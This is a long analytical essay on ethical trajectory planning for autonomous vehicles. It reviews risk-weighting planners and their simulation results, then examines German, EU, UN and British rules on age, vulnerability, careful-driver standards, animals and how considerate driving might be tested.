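Suppose an autonomous vehicle is approaching a pedestrian who has stepped off the kerb, and a car is coming the other way. The vehicle can stay in its lane and pass close to the pedestrian (path A) or swing out towards the oncoming car (path B). The figures are invented.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the pedestrian | 0.008 | 0.0016 |
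| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 0.005 |
| Risk to the occupant | 0.001 | 0.0048 |
| Total risk | 0.009 | 0.0114 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Sum of differences between pairs | 0.016 | 0.0068 |

Path A has the lower total risk. Path B is better for whoever is worst off and spreads the risk more equally.

Geisslinger and colleagues' formulas divide the total and the sum of differences by three here, which does not change either ranking. Their worst-off term does change the result, because it uses harm instead of risk. Suppose a collision would cause the pedestrian a harm of 0.8 on either path, and everyone else's possible harm is lower. The probability of that collision is 1 per cent on path A and 0.2 per cent on path B. The worst harm is 0.8 on both paths, so the term ranks them equally. If driving slightly faster on path B raised the pedestrian's harm to 0.81, the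 term would favour path A, where the pedestrian is five times as likely to be hit.

With the worst-off term tied and nobody at fault, the choice depends on the weights for total risk ($w_B$) and equality ($w_E$). Path B has the lower risk cost if $w_E$ is more than about 26 per cent of $w_B$. If $w_E$ is half of $w_B$ and the pedestrian's responsibility is above about 0.34, path A has the lower risk cost. A limit of 0.006 on each person's risk would rule out path A before the planner scored the paths.

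The responsibility term is hard to justify if the pedestrian is a child. The planner does not use age, so a seven-year-old who runs after a ball could get the same responsibility value as an adult who deliberately blocks the car. Geisslinger and colleagues admit a similar difficulty, that someone who runs into the road carelessly differs morally from someone running for their life, but argue that an algorithm has to work with the information it can reasonably get.

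### Side effects of the formulas

The equality term can reward making someone worse off. If the lowest risk in the scene rises by a small amount $\delta$ and nothing else changes, the total-risk term rises by $w_B\delta/n$ and the equality term falls by $2w_E\delta/n$. The risk cost therefore falls whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations. With those weights, a path that endangered the safest person and helped nobody could score better than a path without that added risk, unless it was also slower or less comfortable. A developer can prevent this by keeping the equality weight below half the total-risk weight.

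Dividing by the number of road users has another drawback. Suppose a child near the kerb has a risk of 0.01 and the only other person is the occupant, whose risk is close to zero. The average risk is 0.005. If the planner includes eighteen parents standing safely on the pavement, the average falls to 0.0005, although the child is in just as much danger. The equality term also shrinks to a tenth, but the penalty for lost time stays the same. A crowd outside a school at home time would therefore weaken the reason to slow down for a child whose risk was below the acceptable limit.

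Geisslinger and colleagues divide by $n$ to keep the costs in the same range whatever the number of road users. This can change which path the planner chooses when it weighs risk against delay, but not when two paths take equally long and are equally comfortable, because the division then affects both in the same way. Summing everyone's risks instead would avoid the problem.

### Results in 2,000 scenarios

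Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes for testing planners. Some scenes came from recordings of real traffic, and researchers had built others to be dangerous. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Geisslinger and colleagues compared the planner with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a "standard" planner, which ignored risk.

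Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner left the vehicle at similar risk but significantly lowered the risk to others, especially vulnerable road users. Vulnerable road users still faced more risk than the vehicle's occupants because a collision would hurt them more. The paper shows the distributions in charts, but its text gives no percentages for these differences.

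Lower risk is partly built into this comparison, because the ethical planner minimises the same quantity that the researchers measure. Harm in simulated accidents is a more independent test, and total harm to road users outside the vehicle was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between estimated risk and simulated harm to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. That may be right, but the study shows a shift in estimated risk and does not yet show fewer injuries to people outside the vehicle.

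### Vulnerability, voluntariness and consent

Minimising total risk can shift danger from one person to another without their consent. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, discusses a patent for choosing a car's position within its lane. In one example, a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. It moves away from the truck because a crash with the small car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers. Goodall thinks this may be legal but seems unfair, although the public might accept it if the manufacturer explained and justified it.

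Other choices that seem sensible have similar effects. A vehicle that leaves extra room behind heavy vehicles could crash more often with small, cheap cars, whose owners are more likely to be poor. A vehicle that maximises safety and must hit one of two motorcyclists will always hit the one wearing a helmet.

Goodall concludes that anyone assessing a person's exposure to risk should consider that person's vulnerability, whether they take the risk voluntarily, and whether they have consented to it. He also quotes questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, such as whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they have any say in it, and whether the decision-maker gains from exposing them.

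A planner can take these considerations into account by multiplying each person's risk by a weight. Geisslinger and colleagues already include vulnerability in the harm estimate, so an extra weight for pedestrians would count their fragility twice unless it expressed a deliberate priority. Their formula has no weight for consent. In the example, if the occupant's risk counts for less than about 37 per cent of its full value because she chose to get into a driverless car, path B has the lower total.

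The oncoming driver has a strong objection to that result. On path A he faces no risk, but on path B he faces the highest risk of the three people. He gains nothing from the robotaxi's trip and had no say in its route. The occupant's consent to her own risk is not a reason to endanger him, so weighting the occupant alone is incomplete. Slowing down before the pedestrian reaches the kerb would avoid the choice and would be worse only on travel time.

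### Risk from other people's positions

A planner normally estimates uncertainty from its own position, but other people do not know where the automated vehicle will go. For example, a car overtaking through a driver's blind spot may accurately predict that driver's path, while the driver does not know the car is there. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) calculate the risk of each collision from both positions. They write $R^{e\leftarrow o}$ for the risk that road user $o$ poses to the automated vehicle $e$, and $R^{o\leftarrow e}$ for the risk that the automated vehicle poses to $o$.

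They compared an "egoistic" planner, which minimises only $R^{e\leftarrow o}$, an "altruistic" planner, which minimises only $R^{o\leftarrow e}$, and a "collective" planner, which minimises the average of the two. Each planner balances risk against keeping to its intended path and speed, and repeatedly recalculates its plan for the next two seconds.

The tests used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from recordings of an American motorway. The altruistic and collective planners each drove every scenario three times, with other road users' uncertainty about the automated vehicle's movements set to low, moderate and high. The egoistic planner drove each scenario once, because its behaviour does not depend on that uncertainty. There were 4,781 simulated drives in total.

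Compared with the egoistic planner, which ignores other people, the collective planner reduced the risk to each of the other road users by between 8.4 and 22.3 per cent and increased the risk to its own vehicle by between 7.5 and 8.7 per cent. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk because it put its own vehicle in a lot of danger without consistently protecting others better than the collective planner did.

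In one merging scene, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers had low uncertainty about the automated vehicle. When their uncertainty was moderate or high, it slowed down and joined behind the second vehicle, where there was more room. On the school street, this would mean passing more cautiously when the children at the kerb have their backs to the car, as a considerate driver does.

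Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for considering risk only from the vehicle's position and ignoring differences between road users. The criticism is fair regarding the earlier planner's treatment of uncertainty, but too broad regarding harm, because the planner's formula already gives a pedestrian and a car very different harm values in the same collision.

The 2026 study covers only traffic between vehicles, so its percentages do not show how much the method would protect a pedestrian. Other road users follow fixed trajectories and never brake or swerve in response. The researchers set the levels of uncertainty by hand because models of what other people expect from a vehicle are still at an early stage. All other road users in a scene have the same uncertainty about the automated vehicle, so the simulation cannot include one child who is watching the car and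 another who is not.

### Learning to limit risk

A planner can also learn by trial and error, without scoring a list of paths during the drive. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Their system, EthicAR, is rewarded for making progress, keeping a suitable speed and arriving. It must also keep a separate measure of risk, added up over the drive, below a set limit. This measure combines Geisslinger and colleagues' terms for total risk, equality and the worst possible harm, but leaves out their responsibility term.

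The separate cost is useful because the reward alone is a poor guide to what matters. Reaching the destination earns 25 points, hitting another vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, the same as driving off the road.

High risks are rare in ordinary traffic, so most training experience contains no sign of danger. Li and Okhrin therefore made the software revisit more often the experiences it could learn most from. They trained it on 1,300 scenarios from recordings of real American traffic and tested it on 75 others. A standard system learned without any risk cost, and a selfish version of EthicAR counted only the risk to its own vehicle. The table gives average risks at the strictest cost limit, 0.6.

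| System | Risk to others | Risk to own vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The selfish version achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction in risk to others. Li and Okhrin explain that a vehicle that chooses smoother and safer paths for itself also creates fewer hazards for people nearby. Counting other people's risk brought a further improvement, but the results varied widely between scenarios. They also report that the ethical version was safer for its own vehicle than the selfish one, but this held at only two of the three cost limits. At the loosest limit, the risk to the vehicle itself was 0.025 for the selfish version and 0.031 for the ethical one.

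Including ethical terms in the cost function did not guarantee better behaviour. Li and Okhrin tested a simpler system without EthicAR's memory of earlier moments. At the strictest limit, its ethical version put others at more risk than its selfish version did (0.213 against 0.158). Behaviour depends on both what the cost function contains and whether the software learns to keep the cost within the limit.

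In one scene, the vehicle follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard system and the simpler versions try to overtake with little room to spare. EthicAR stays behind the cyclist and keeps its highest risk to others at about 0.1. In another scene, two vehicles are about to turn left across each other's paths. The standard system comes within 0.4 seconds of a collision before the other vehicle clears, while EthicAR yields and has the lowest risk of the systems tested.

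The paper demonstrates weak sensitivity, although its subtitle refers to moral reasoning. The system's behaviour varies with risk, but nothing in the system treats the cyclist's safety as a reason. Its behaviour is also harder to inspect than that of Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. An engineer can list the candidate paths in their planner and find which term decided the choice. EthicAR's trained network directly produces a target speed, lateral position and planning time, with no comparable list of reasons.

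### Errors in the estimates

All of these planners depend on estimates that could be wrong. In the example with the pedestrian, path A has the lower total risk when the chance of hitting the pedestrian is 1 per cent. If the true chance on that path is above 1.3 per cent and the other figures are correct, path B has the lower total. A prediction network would have to be extremely accurate to tell these probabilities apart. Geisslinger's planner uses a popular network that Tolksdorf and colleagues found often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident, particularly about the first moments of a prediction. When a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with one from a simple model in which the road user keeps the same speed and rate of turning.

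Li and Okhrin calculated risk from the path each pedestrian and cyclist followed in the recording, with random noise added, rather than from predictions. The trained system does not receive these paths while it drives, but its training and its risk scores both depend on knowing roughly where each person went. The study also assumes that the sensors accurately report everyone nearby. Li and Okhrin name predicting the movements of pedestrians and cyclists as a next step.

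Geisslinger notes that harm estimates are limited because a vehicle cannot tell how many people are in another car or where they are sitting. Impacts on the driver's side looked worse in the American data because somebody is always in the driver's seat, so he treated both sides alike. Leaving age out of the estimates satisfies the ethics codes that forbid discrimination, but Goodall cites research showing that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old. A planner that uses neither age nor a substitute for it will underestimate the danger to an elderly pedestrian.

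Geisslinger and colleagues reply that no model will be perfect and that errors should not stop engineers from starting to include ethical considerations. They add that human drivers mostly act on instinct in such situations and do not calculate risks. This is a good defence against demands for perfection, but it is weaker when the planner has to choose between two close totals, because precise figures hide how uncertain the inputs are. A developer could treat totals within the margin of error as equal and choose the slower path.

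### Setting the weights

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the debate as one about principles that have lost their original context and can directly oppose each other. Geisslinger's dissertation accepts that the principles conflict and gives this as a reason for combining them. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but the conflict between the principles then becomes a disagreement about the weights.

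To set the weights, Geisslinger designed an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, with a target of about 200 participants. Each person answers nine questions with two options each. In the spirit of Rawls, participants are not personally involved in the situations they judge. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights. With the worst-off term tied, choosing path B in the example implies that equality should have at least 26 per cent of the weight of total risk. Like other studies of public attitudes, the survey cannot show that the weights people accept are justified.

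Geisslinger and colleagues say the weights should come from a social consensus among all road users. They also say that different countries, cultures or even individuals may want different weights, and describe user choice as important. These aims conflict if a passenger can choose a setting that increases the risk to pedestrians. The researchers' own concern about selfish cars is a reason not to leave this choice to passengers. Paulo and Kirchmair later wrote a book on regulating such dilemmas. According to Hölzer's (2025) review, *Enter Technico*, they argue that the public has to decide.

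How a planner weighs travel time against risk may matter more than how it balances ethical principles, because the first applies on every trip. Goodall describes an example from a Google patent in which the planner evaluates whether a car behind a truck should change lanes to see the traffic light. The patent assigns a penalty of 1 to the chance of hitting a pedestrian and 50 to interfering with a planned right turn. Goodall notes that these values are only illustrative, but they show how easily a planner can give an inconvenience more weight than the risk to a person.

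Official values at least provide a starting point. Goodall quotes 2015 figures from the US Department of Transportation: $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At that rate, delaying one passenger by thirty seconds costs about 11 cents, so slowing down is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a death by more than about one in 85 million. Suppose there is a child behind one in 20 of the cars parked outside the school, and one in 10,000 of these hidden children steps out just as the vehicle passes. The delay is then justified if slowing down would save a life in at least about one in 400 of the cases where a child steps out. Goodall warns against using such values when a death is nearly certain, and suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply with the probability of losing it.

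### People who do not react

In all three studies, other road users follow recorded paths, simple models or fixed predictions, so the simulations leave out part of what makes traffic difficult. A real pedestrian who notices the car slowing may start to cross, and a cyclist who feels crowded may swerve towards the kerb. A planner tuned in a simulator without these reactions could end up too cautious or not cautious enough.

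Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of their tests because the simulated road users behave the same way whatever the vehicle does. They had justified the principle partly by arguing that pedestrians would, in the long term, stop stepping in front of the car if they knew it would give them less protection for breaking the rules. Testing that claim would require people who can learn how the car behaves, and a way to study them without putting them in danger.

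## What laws and regulations require vehicles to notice

The designers of the simulated planners could weigh each person's risk as they liked. Manufacturers have less freedom, because laws and official codes require vehicles to respond to some features and to ignore a few, with age in both groups.

### Age before a crash and during one

In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules in its report *Automated and Connected Driving*. Under the ninth rule, when an accident is unavoidable, software may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and may not offset one victim against another. The commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

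The rule reflects German constitutional law. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not use the passengers' lives as a means of saving other people.

Parliament put part of the Commission's rule into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. Under section 1e, a vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some damage is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what it might damage and put human life first. If every option endangers someone's life, it must not weight the lives by personal characteristics.

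German law does not require a vehicle to ignore age altogether, because section 1e also requires it to obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers. One of these, section 3(2a) of the Road Traffic Regulations, requires drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people in need of help, especially by slowing down and being ready to brake. To comply, a vehicle that could not tell children from adults would have to treat every pedestrian as a child.

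Under German law, age can therefore be a reason for caution on the school street but not for choosing between victims. The Munich planner goes further than these rules require by leaving age out of its harm estimates.

The legal rule on using age changes when a collision becomes unavoidable. This is hard to implement because a planner calculates risk in the same way a hundred metres from a child and half a second before an impact. One solution is to use age to predict how people will move and to set the approach speed, but not to compare possible collisions. An engineer can check this in a planner with separate modules. In a system that uses one neural network for everything, a tester would have to change a simulated person's apparent age and see whether the vehicle steers differently.

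### Vulnerability and people outside the vehicle

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, also bans weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. It prohibits putting the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside, which addresses Geisslinger and colleagues' worry that manufacturers will program cars to protect their own passengers first. Under the regulation, the strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision should also take road users' vulnerability into account.

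Vulnerability overlaps with personal characteristics such as age, because older people are more likely to die in a crash. If a vehicle had to hit either a 70-year-old or a 20-year-old, considering vulnerability would mean steering away from the older person, which would be a choice based on age. The two provisions are compatible if vulnerability is defined only by how someone is travelling. A cyclist of any age would then count as vulnerable because she has no car body to protect her.

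The European Commission's expert group on the ethics of driverless mobility took roughly this approach in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). The fifth of its 20 recommendations is to redress inequalities in vulnerability between categories of road users. Vehicles may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as everyone else, and should adapt to them rather than the other way around. The group also recommended that no category of road user be at greater risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. Santoni de Sio, whose tracking condition requires vehicles to respond to human reasons, was the group's rapporteur.

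On this reading, vulnerability depends only on how someone is travelling, so a frail man of 80 and an athlete of 20 on the same pavement count as equally vulnerable. That is the intended result when a vehicle must choose between them, but it is a mistake when the vehicle is choosing a speed to pass the 80-year-old. The Ethics Commission's fifth rule applies before such a choice between people arises. It requires vehicles to drive defensively and with anticipation, posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

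The Commission's rules also protect bystanders more clearly than the EU regulation does. Suppose a vehicle with two passengers can either hit a wall or swerve onto the pavement, where one pedestrian is standing. A planner that gives all three people equal weight might swerve, and the EU regulation does not clearly forbid this, because the planner has not subordinated the pedestrian's life to anyone else's. The Commission's ninth rule forbids swerving here, because it bars people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing those who do not.

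ISO 39003 (2023), an international standard on ethical considerations for the safety of autonomous vehicles, is less specific than any of these texts. It gives guidance on ethical matters to consider when designing a vehicle's decision process, but does not prescribe what the vehicle should decide. A company could follow the standard and still set the penalty for delay too high, although the company would have a record of considering the question.

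### The two United Nations instruments

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted two instruments on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China and lets each member decide whether to put a regulation into national law. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States were among those that voted for the global regulation, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

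Regulation No. 185 did not enter into force with the vote. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote, which does not fit this procedure.

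The rules cover ordinary driving, which they call nominal, as well as critical situations and failures of the system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, quotes three of the behavioural clauses from the draft of the global regulation:

- The vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision".
- The system must notice and react to whatever is relevant to the "dynamic driving task", meaning steering, braking and the other work of driving.
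- If a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity".

Under the second clause, the vehicle only has to notice what is relevant to its driving. When it passes a school, this includes children at the kerb and a parked car that could hide another child. It probably doesn't include a grandfather who has fallen well away from the vehicle's path, so the vehicle could drive past him and still comply with this clause.

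The first clause depends on what it means to cause a collision. If a child runs out from behind a parked car and a robotaxi travelling at the speed limit hits her, one engineer could say that the child caused the collision and another that the robotaxi's speed did. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety was an attempt to settle such disputes in advance with rules about a proper response. The third clause does not specify whose injuries count towards severity. A slower crash into a pedestrian can be worse for the people involved than a faster one into a wall.

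Sidley notes that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

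For the school street, a manufacturer might claim in its safety case that the vehicle never passes a parked car too fast to stop for a child running out at 2.8 m/s. It would support the claim with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads, and the approval authority could ask the manufacturer why it chose 2.8 m/s.

This approach has the advantage of making manufacturers consider the features of the place where their vehicles will drive, including ones that no international committee would think of. But two authorities could accept different speeds for the same street. China told a meeting in January 2026 that its national regulation, based on the draft global one, would contain additional and more detailed provisions.

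The regulation's requirements also don't fully match its assessment provisions. In a paper for the October 2026 meeting of the working group on automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain identified requirements with no specific assessment provisions and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirements. It asked whether to keep, change or remove the assessment section. Manufacturers must still meet a requirement that has no matching assessment provision, but inspectors may check it differently or not at all.

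A guidance document is meant to reduce such differences. Its drafters settled nearly 60 requests for changes at a meeting in Brussels in July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the responsible working party then sent it to the World Forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. If adopted then, the guidance would come about two months after Regulation No. 185 enters into force.

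American federal policy is at an earlier stage. The United States voted for the global regulation, and in July 2026 its road safety agency, NHTSA, began collecting comments on an update to its voluntary guidance. The update may include chapters on work zones, behavioural competencies and safety cases. Comments are open until 31 July 2027.

### The careful and competent driver

Under the UN regulation, an automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same standard, but words it as "careful and competent". *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department for Transport, explains that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or skilled but careless.

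The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in England, Wales and Scotland, had considered requiring an automated vehicle to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. These standards would lead to different driving on the school street. A fleet that passed every parked car at 30 km/h might still be safer overall than the average driver if it reacted quickly elsewhere. It might also avoid causing accidents through its own fault, if children who ran out were held legally responsible. The first standard is the most demanding here because it would require the vehicle to slow down wherever a competent and careful driver would.

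When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56 per cent of respondents to its consultation supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some critics thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired. Others doubted that vehicles could meet it, and many wanted to know what it meant.

The UN drafters have not settled on a single meaning either. Under guidance text discussed in July 2026, a manufacturer explains how it determines and applies the concept, taking national circumstances into account. It may use a reference driver model, which calculates how a good driver would react in a given scenario, or a list of good driving behaviours, or both. The guidance does not favour any of these approaches.

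A reference driver model sets a clear standard for scenarios such as a car cutting in, where reaction time and braking matter most. It is less useful for deciding how a vehicle should pass a child crying on the kerb, unless someone has added a rule for that. A list of behaviours can include such situations, but an assessor then has to judge whether the vehicle showed the behaviour.

The British government prefers to assess automated vehicles by their behaviour. Its Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs driving tests, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt the framework that driving examiners use so that it applies to these vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which is considering how to assess automated lane keeping, defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

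### Britain's ten draft principles

*Automated vehicles*, published on 17 June 2026, contains a draft statement of ten safety principles. They cover traffic law, control of the vehicle, hazards, road and weather conditions, predictability, safety for all, interaction with other road users, emergency services, operating limits and local conditions. The Secretary of State for Transport must have "particular regard" to the final statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, which is a weaker requirement than making every vehicle satisfy each principle. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, and the government may still change the wording.

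Principle 1 requires vehicles to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, which contains some of the most specific instructions on what a driver should notice. It advises drivers to go slowly past parked vehicles, especially ice cream vans, because children are more interested in ice cream than in traffic. A manufacturer's perception software may have no category for these vans. The Code also sets gaps and speeds that a tester can measure: drivers should leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 mph, and should pass horses at under 10 mph with at least two metres to spare.

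Principle 3 requires vehicles to predict and detect potential as well as existing hazards, and to take "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm". This is close to the definition of moral sensitivity as noticing, weighing and acting. Because the principle includes potential hazards, a vehicle must respond to the double-parked car before a child appears. Assuming that hidden children stay on the pavement would be hard to reconcile with the principle.

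However, "contextually appropriate" does not specify what running speed the designer should assume for the child. A vehicle that slows to 25 km/h beside the parked car and one that slows to 9 km/h have both responded to a potential hazard. The principle excludes a vehicle that does not slow at all when danger is likely, but an assessor would need another source to choose between the two speeds.

### Safety for all

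Principle 6 requires vehicles to improve road safety "for all". The explanation below it is weaker and requires only that vehicles avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The consultation paper also states that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety.

These statements lead to different answers in a simple case. Suppose automated vehicles arrive in a city and yearly injuries change as follows (the figures are invented).

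| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 100 | 40 |
| Pedestrians | 50 | 45 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 160 | 99 |

Injuries fall by 38 per cent overall but rise by 40 per cent among cyclists. The fleet fails if the rule is that no group may be worse off. If the rule forbids only a disproportionate increase, the result depends on what the increase is compared with, which the draft does not specify. A manufacturer can compare it with the benefit to everyone else and point out that four more cyclists were injured while there were 65 fewer injuries to other people. But a 40 per cent increase looks disproportionate when compared with the cyclists' earlier risk.

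If twice as many people cycle the same distances because the streets feel safer, and injuries rise by 40 per cent, the risk to each cyclist has fallen by 30 per cent. The principle refers to risk, so injuries per kilometre cycled would be a better measure for the city than yearly totals.

The EU expert group's recommendation is easier to apply, because it requires that no category of road user be worse off than with conventional driving. It is also stricter, because a tiny increase in risk for a small group could block a change that saves many lives. A regulator might reasonably accept some flexibility, but then it should publish the largest increase it would tolerate. Even with a published limit, an early fleet could not show that it complied, since the government expects the first deployments to produce too little data even for an overall numerical target.

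### Consideration for people more at risk

Principle 7 requires vehicles to interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. Its explanation says that vehicles should show consideration towards pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, as well as children, older adults and disabled people. Unlike the EU regulation's provision on vulnerability, this list cannot be read as referring only to how someone is travelling, so a vehicle has to notice, or at least allow for, age and disability.

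The main sentence is a little narrow. The people "most at risk in the event of a collision" are those whom an impact would hurt most, but the principle should also cover people who are more likely to be hit. A healthy deaf adult would not suffer worse injuries than a hearing person, but he may step into the road without hearing the car. The explanation includes disabled people "more at risk", which can cover him.

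No camera can reliably detect deafness, so a vehicle cannot always rely on classifying people to treat them considerately. It can instead respond to behaviour, for example by slowing for anyone who has not turned towards it. This also protects people wearing headphones, and does not require the company to collect guesses about disabilities.

Unlike the German and EU rules, the British draft does not forbid a vehicle to choose between victims by age. Under Principle 7, a vehicle should show consideration around children and older adults, and under Principle 6 it should minimise potential harm. A manufacturer could read the two together as permission to protect the person with the most to lose. Adding the German distinction between being cautious before a crash and preferring some victims over others during one would remove the doubt.

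The government also left explainability out of the ten principles because it thinks other parts of the regulatory system can handle it better. Assessors will still need explainability to find out whether a vehicle that slows near a child is responding to the child. Japan raised a similar concern at the UN in October 2026 about systems that use a single AI model from perception to decision. It proposed identifying these systems' problems before considering specific requirements.

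### Animals as road users

At a meeting in May 2026, a month before the UN vote, an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals and other sentient beings, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Other experts replied that the draft already treated animals as relevant. A table in the draft's fifth annex lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts said the definition was critical and asked whether a driving system should have to respond to insects, for example. The experts agreed to explore the proposal further at the Brussels meeting in July, after the vote.

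The insect objection is stronger than it sounds, because a definition applies wherever the regulation uses the term. If "road users" included insects, a duty to avoid collisions with other road users would cover moths, which no car can avoid hitting on a summer night in the countryside. Applying the rule literally would stop traffic, and if inspectors ignored it for moths, manufacturers could argue that inspectors should also ignore it for hedgehogs.

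But the objection does not justify leaving out dogs and horses. The Road Traffic Act 1988 requires British drivers to stop after an accident that injures a horse, cow, donkey, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog. The list is somewhat arbitrary (it leaves out cats), but it shows that a legislature can protect some animals without protecting moths. A UN definition could set a minimum size, or cover only animals that the vehicle can detect in time to respond safely.

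Three proposals for the guidance document were more cautious. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to clarify understanding of the term "other road user"* summarises one that would interpret the term as covering two classes. The first is those who use the road intentionally and know the traffic rules. The second is other sentient beings, such as children and animals, that may be in a vehicle's path but cannot be expected to react predictably to signals or rules. A safety case would address both classes and allow for the less predictable behaviour of the second where relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain.

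The second proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to add children and animals to safety-revelent object examples*, would add animals and children to a list of safety-relevant objects, including those beside the road or underneath the vehicle. A roof sensor that detects a dog 50 metres ahead may miss a cat asleep behind the front wheel, so mentioning the space under the vehicle could affect where manufacturers put sensors. The third, GlobalAutoRegs' *Driving situations with animals*, would add animals to the examples of what a vehicle may encounter, so that test scenarios include them.

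Grouping children with animals makes sense for noticing them and predicting their movements, because a toddler and a dog can both run after a ball without looking, and neither knows what an indicator light means. The grouping makes less sense for weighing harms, because the German Ethics Commission's seventh rule requires vehicles to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Braking hard for a squirrel with a motorcyclist close behind would endanger a person to save an animal, while a child in the same place would justify the braking. A manufacturer could put children and animals in one class for prediction and give them very different weights in the planner.

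It is unclear what became of the proposals. According to the published summary of the Brussels meeting, participants accepted numerous amendments to the guidance, but the summary does not mention animals. The published summaries of the group's next phase of work do not mention them either, though they list subjects including remote assistance, priority vehicles and end-to-end AI. For now, the best support for animals in the UN rules is the annex, which already gives manufacturers a reason to test for them.

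### Whether "considerate" can be tested

Driving without reasonable consideration for others is an offence in Britain, so courts there already decide whether people drive considerately. Prosecutors' examples include flashing headlights to make other drivers give way and splashing pedestrians by driving through a puddle. A vehicle that responded only to collision risk would drive through the puddle, because the pedestrian would get wet but would not be in danger.

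Courts judge whether driving was considerate one incident at a time, after it has happened, with witnesses. Regulators approving a vehicle have to judge in advance how it will behave on millions of trips, so they need to define "considerate" in terms they can apply beforehand. Suppose two vehicles stop for an elderly woman with a walking frame on a zebra crossing. One stops four metres away and waits until she reaches the pavement. The other stops a metre away and edges forward as she passes its bonnet. Neither touches her, but most people would call only the first considerate.

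A tester can measure how far from the crossing each vehicle stopped, how fast it crept and how long it waited. Researchers could ask older pedestrians which distances feel threatening and set minimum values from their answers. Some measurements also have a known connection with safety. In a paper submitted to the UN working group in October 2026, the European Commission described tests of two indicators on American recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, so it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

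But a manufacturer that knows the thresholds can build a vehicle that meets them and is still inconsiderate. The second vehicle could stop at the required distance and sound its horn to hurry her. A rule about the horn would help until the vehicle hurried her in another way, such as by revving its engine or flashing its lights.

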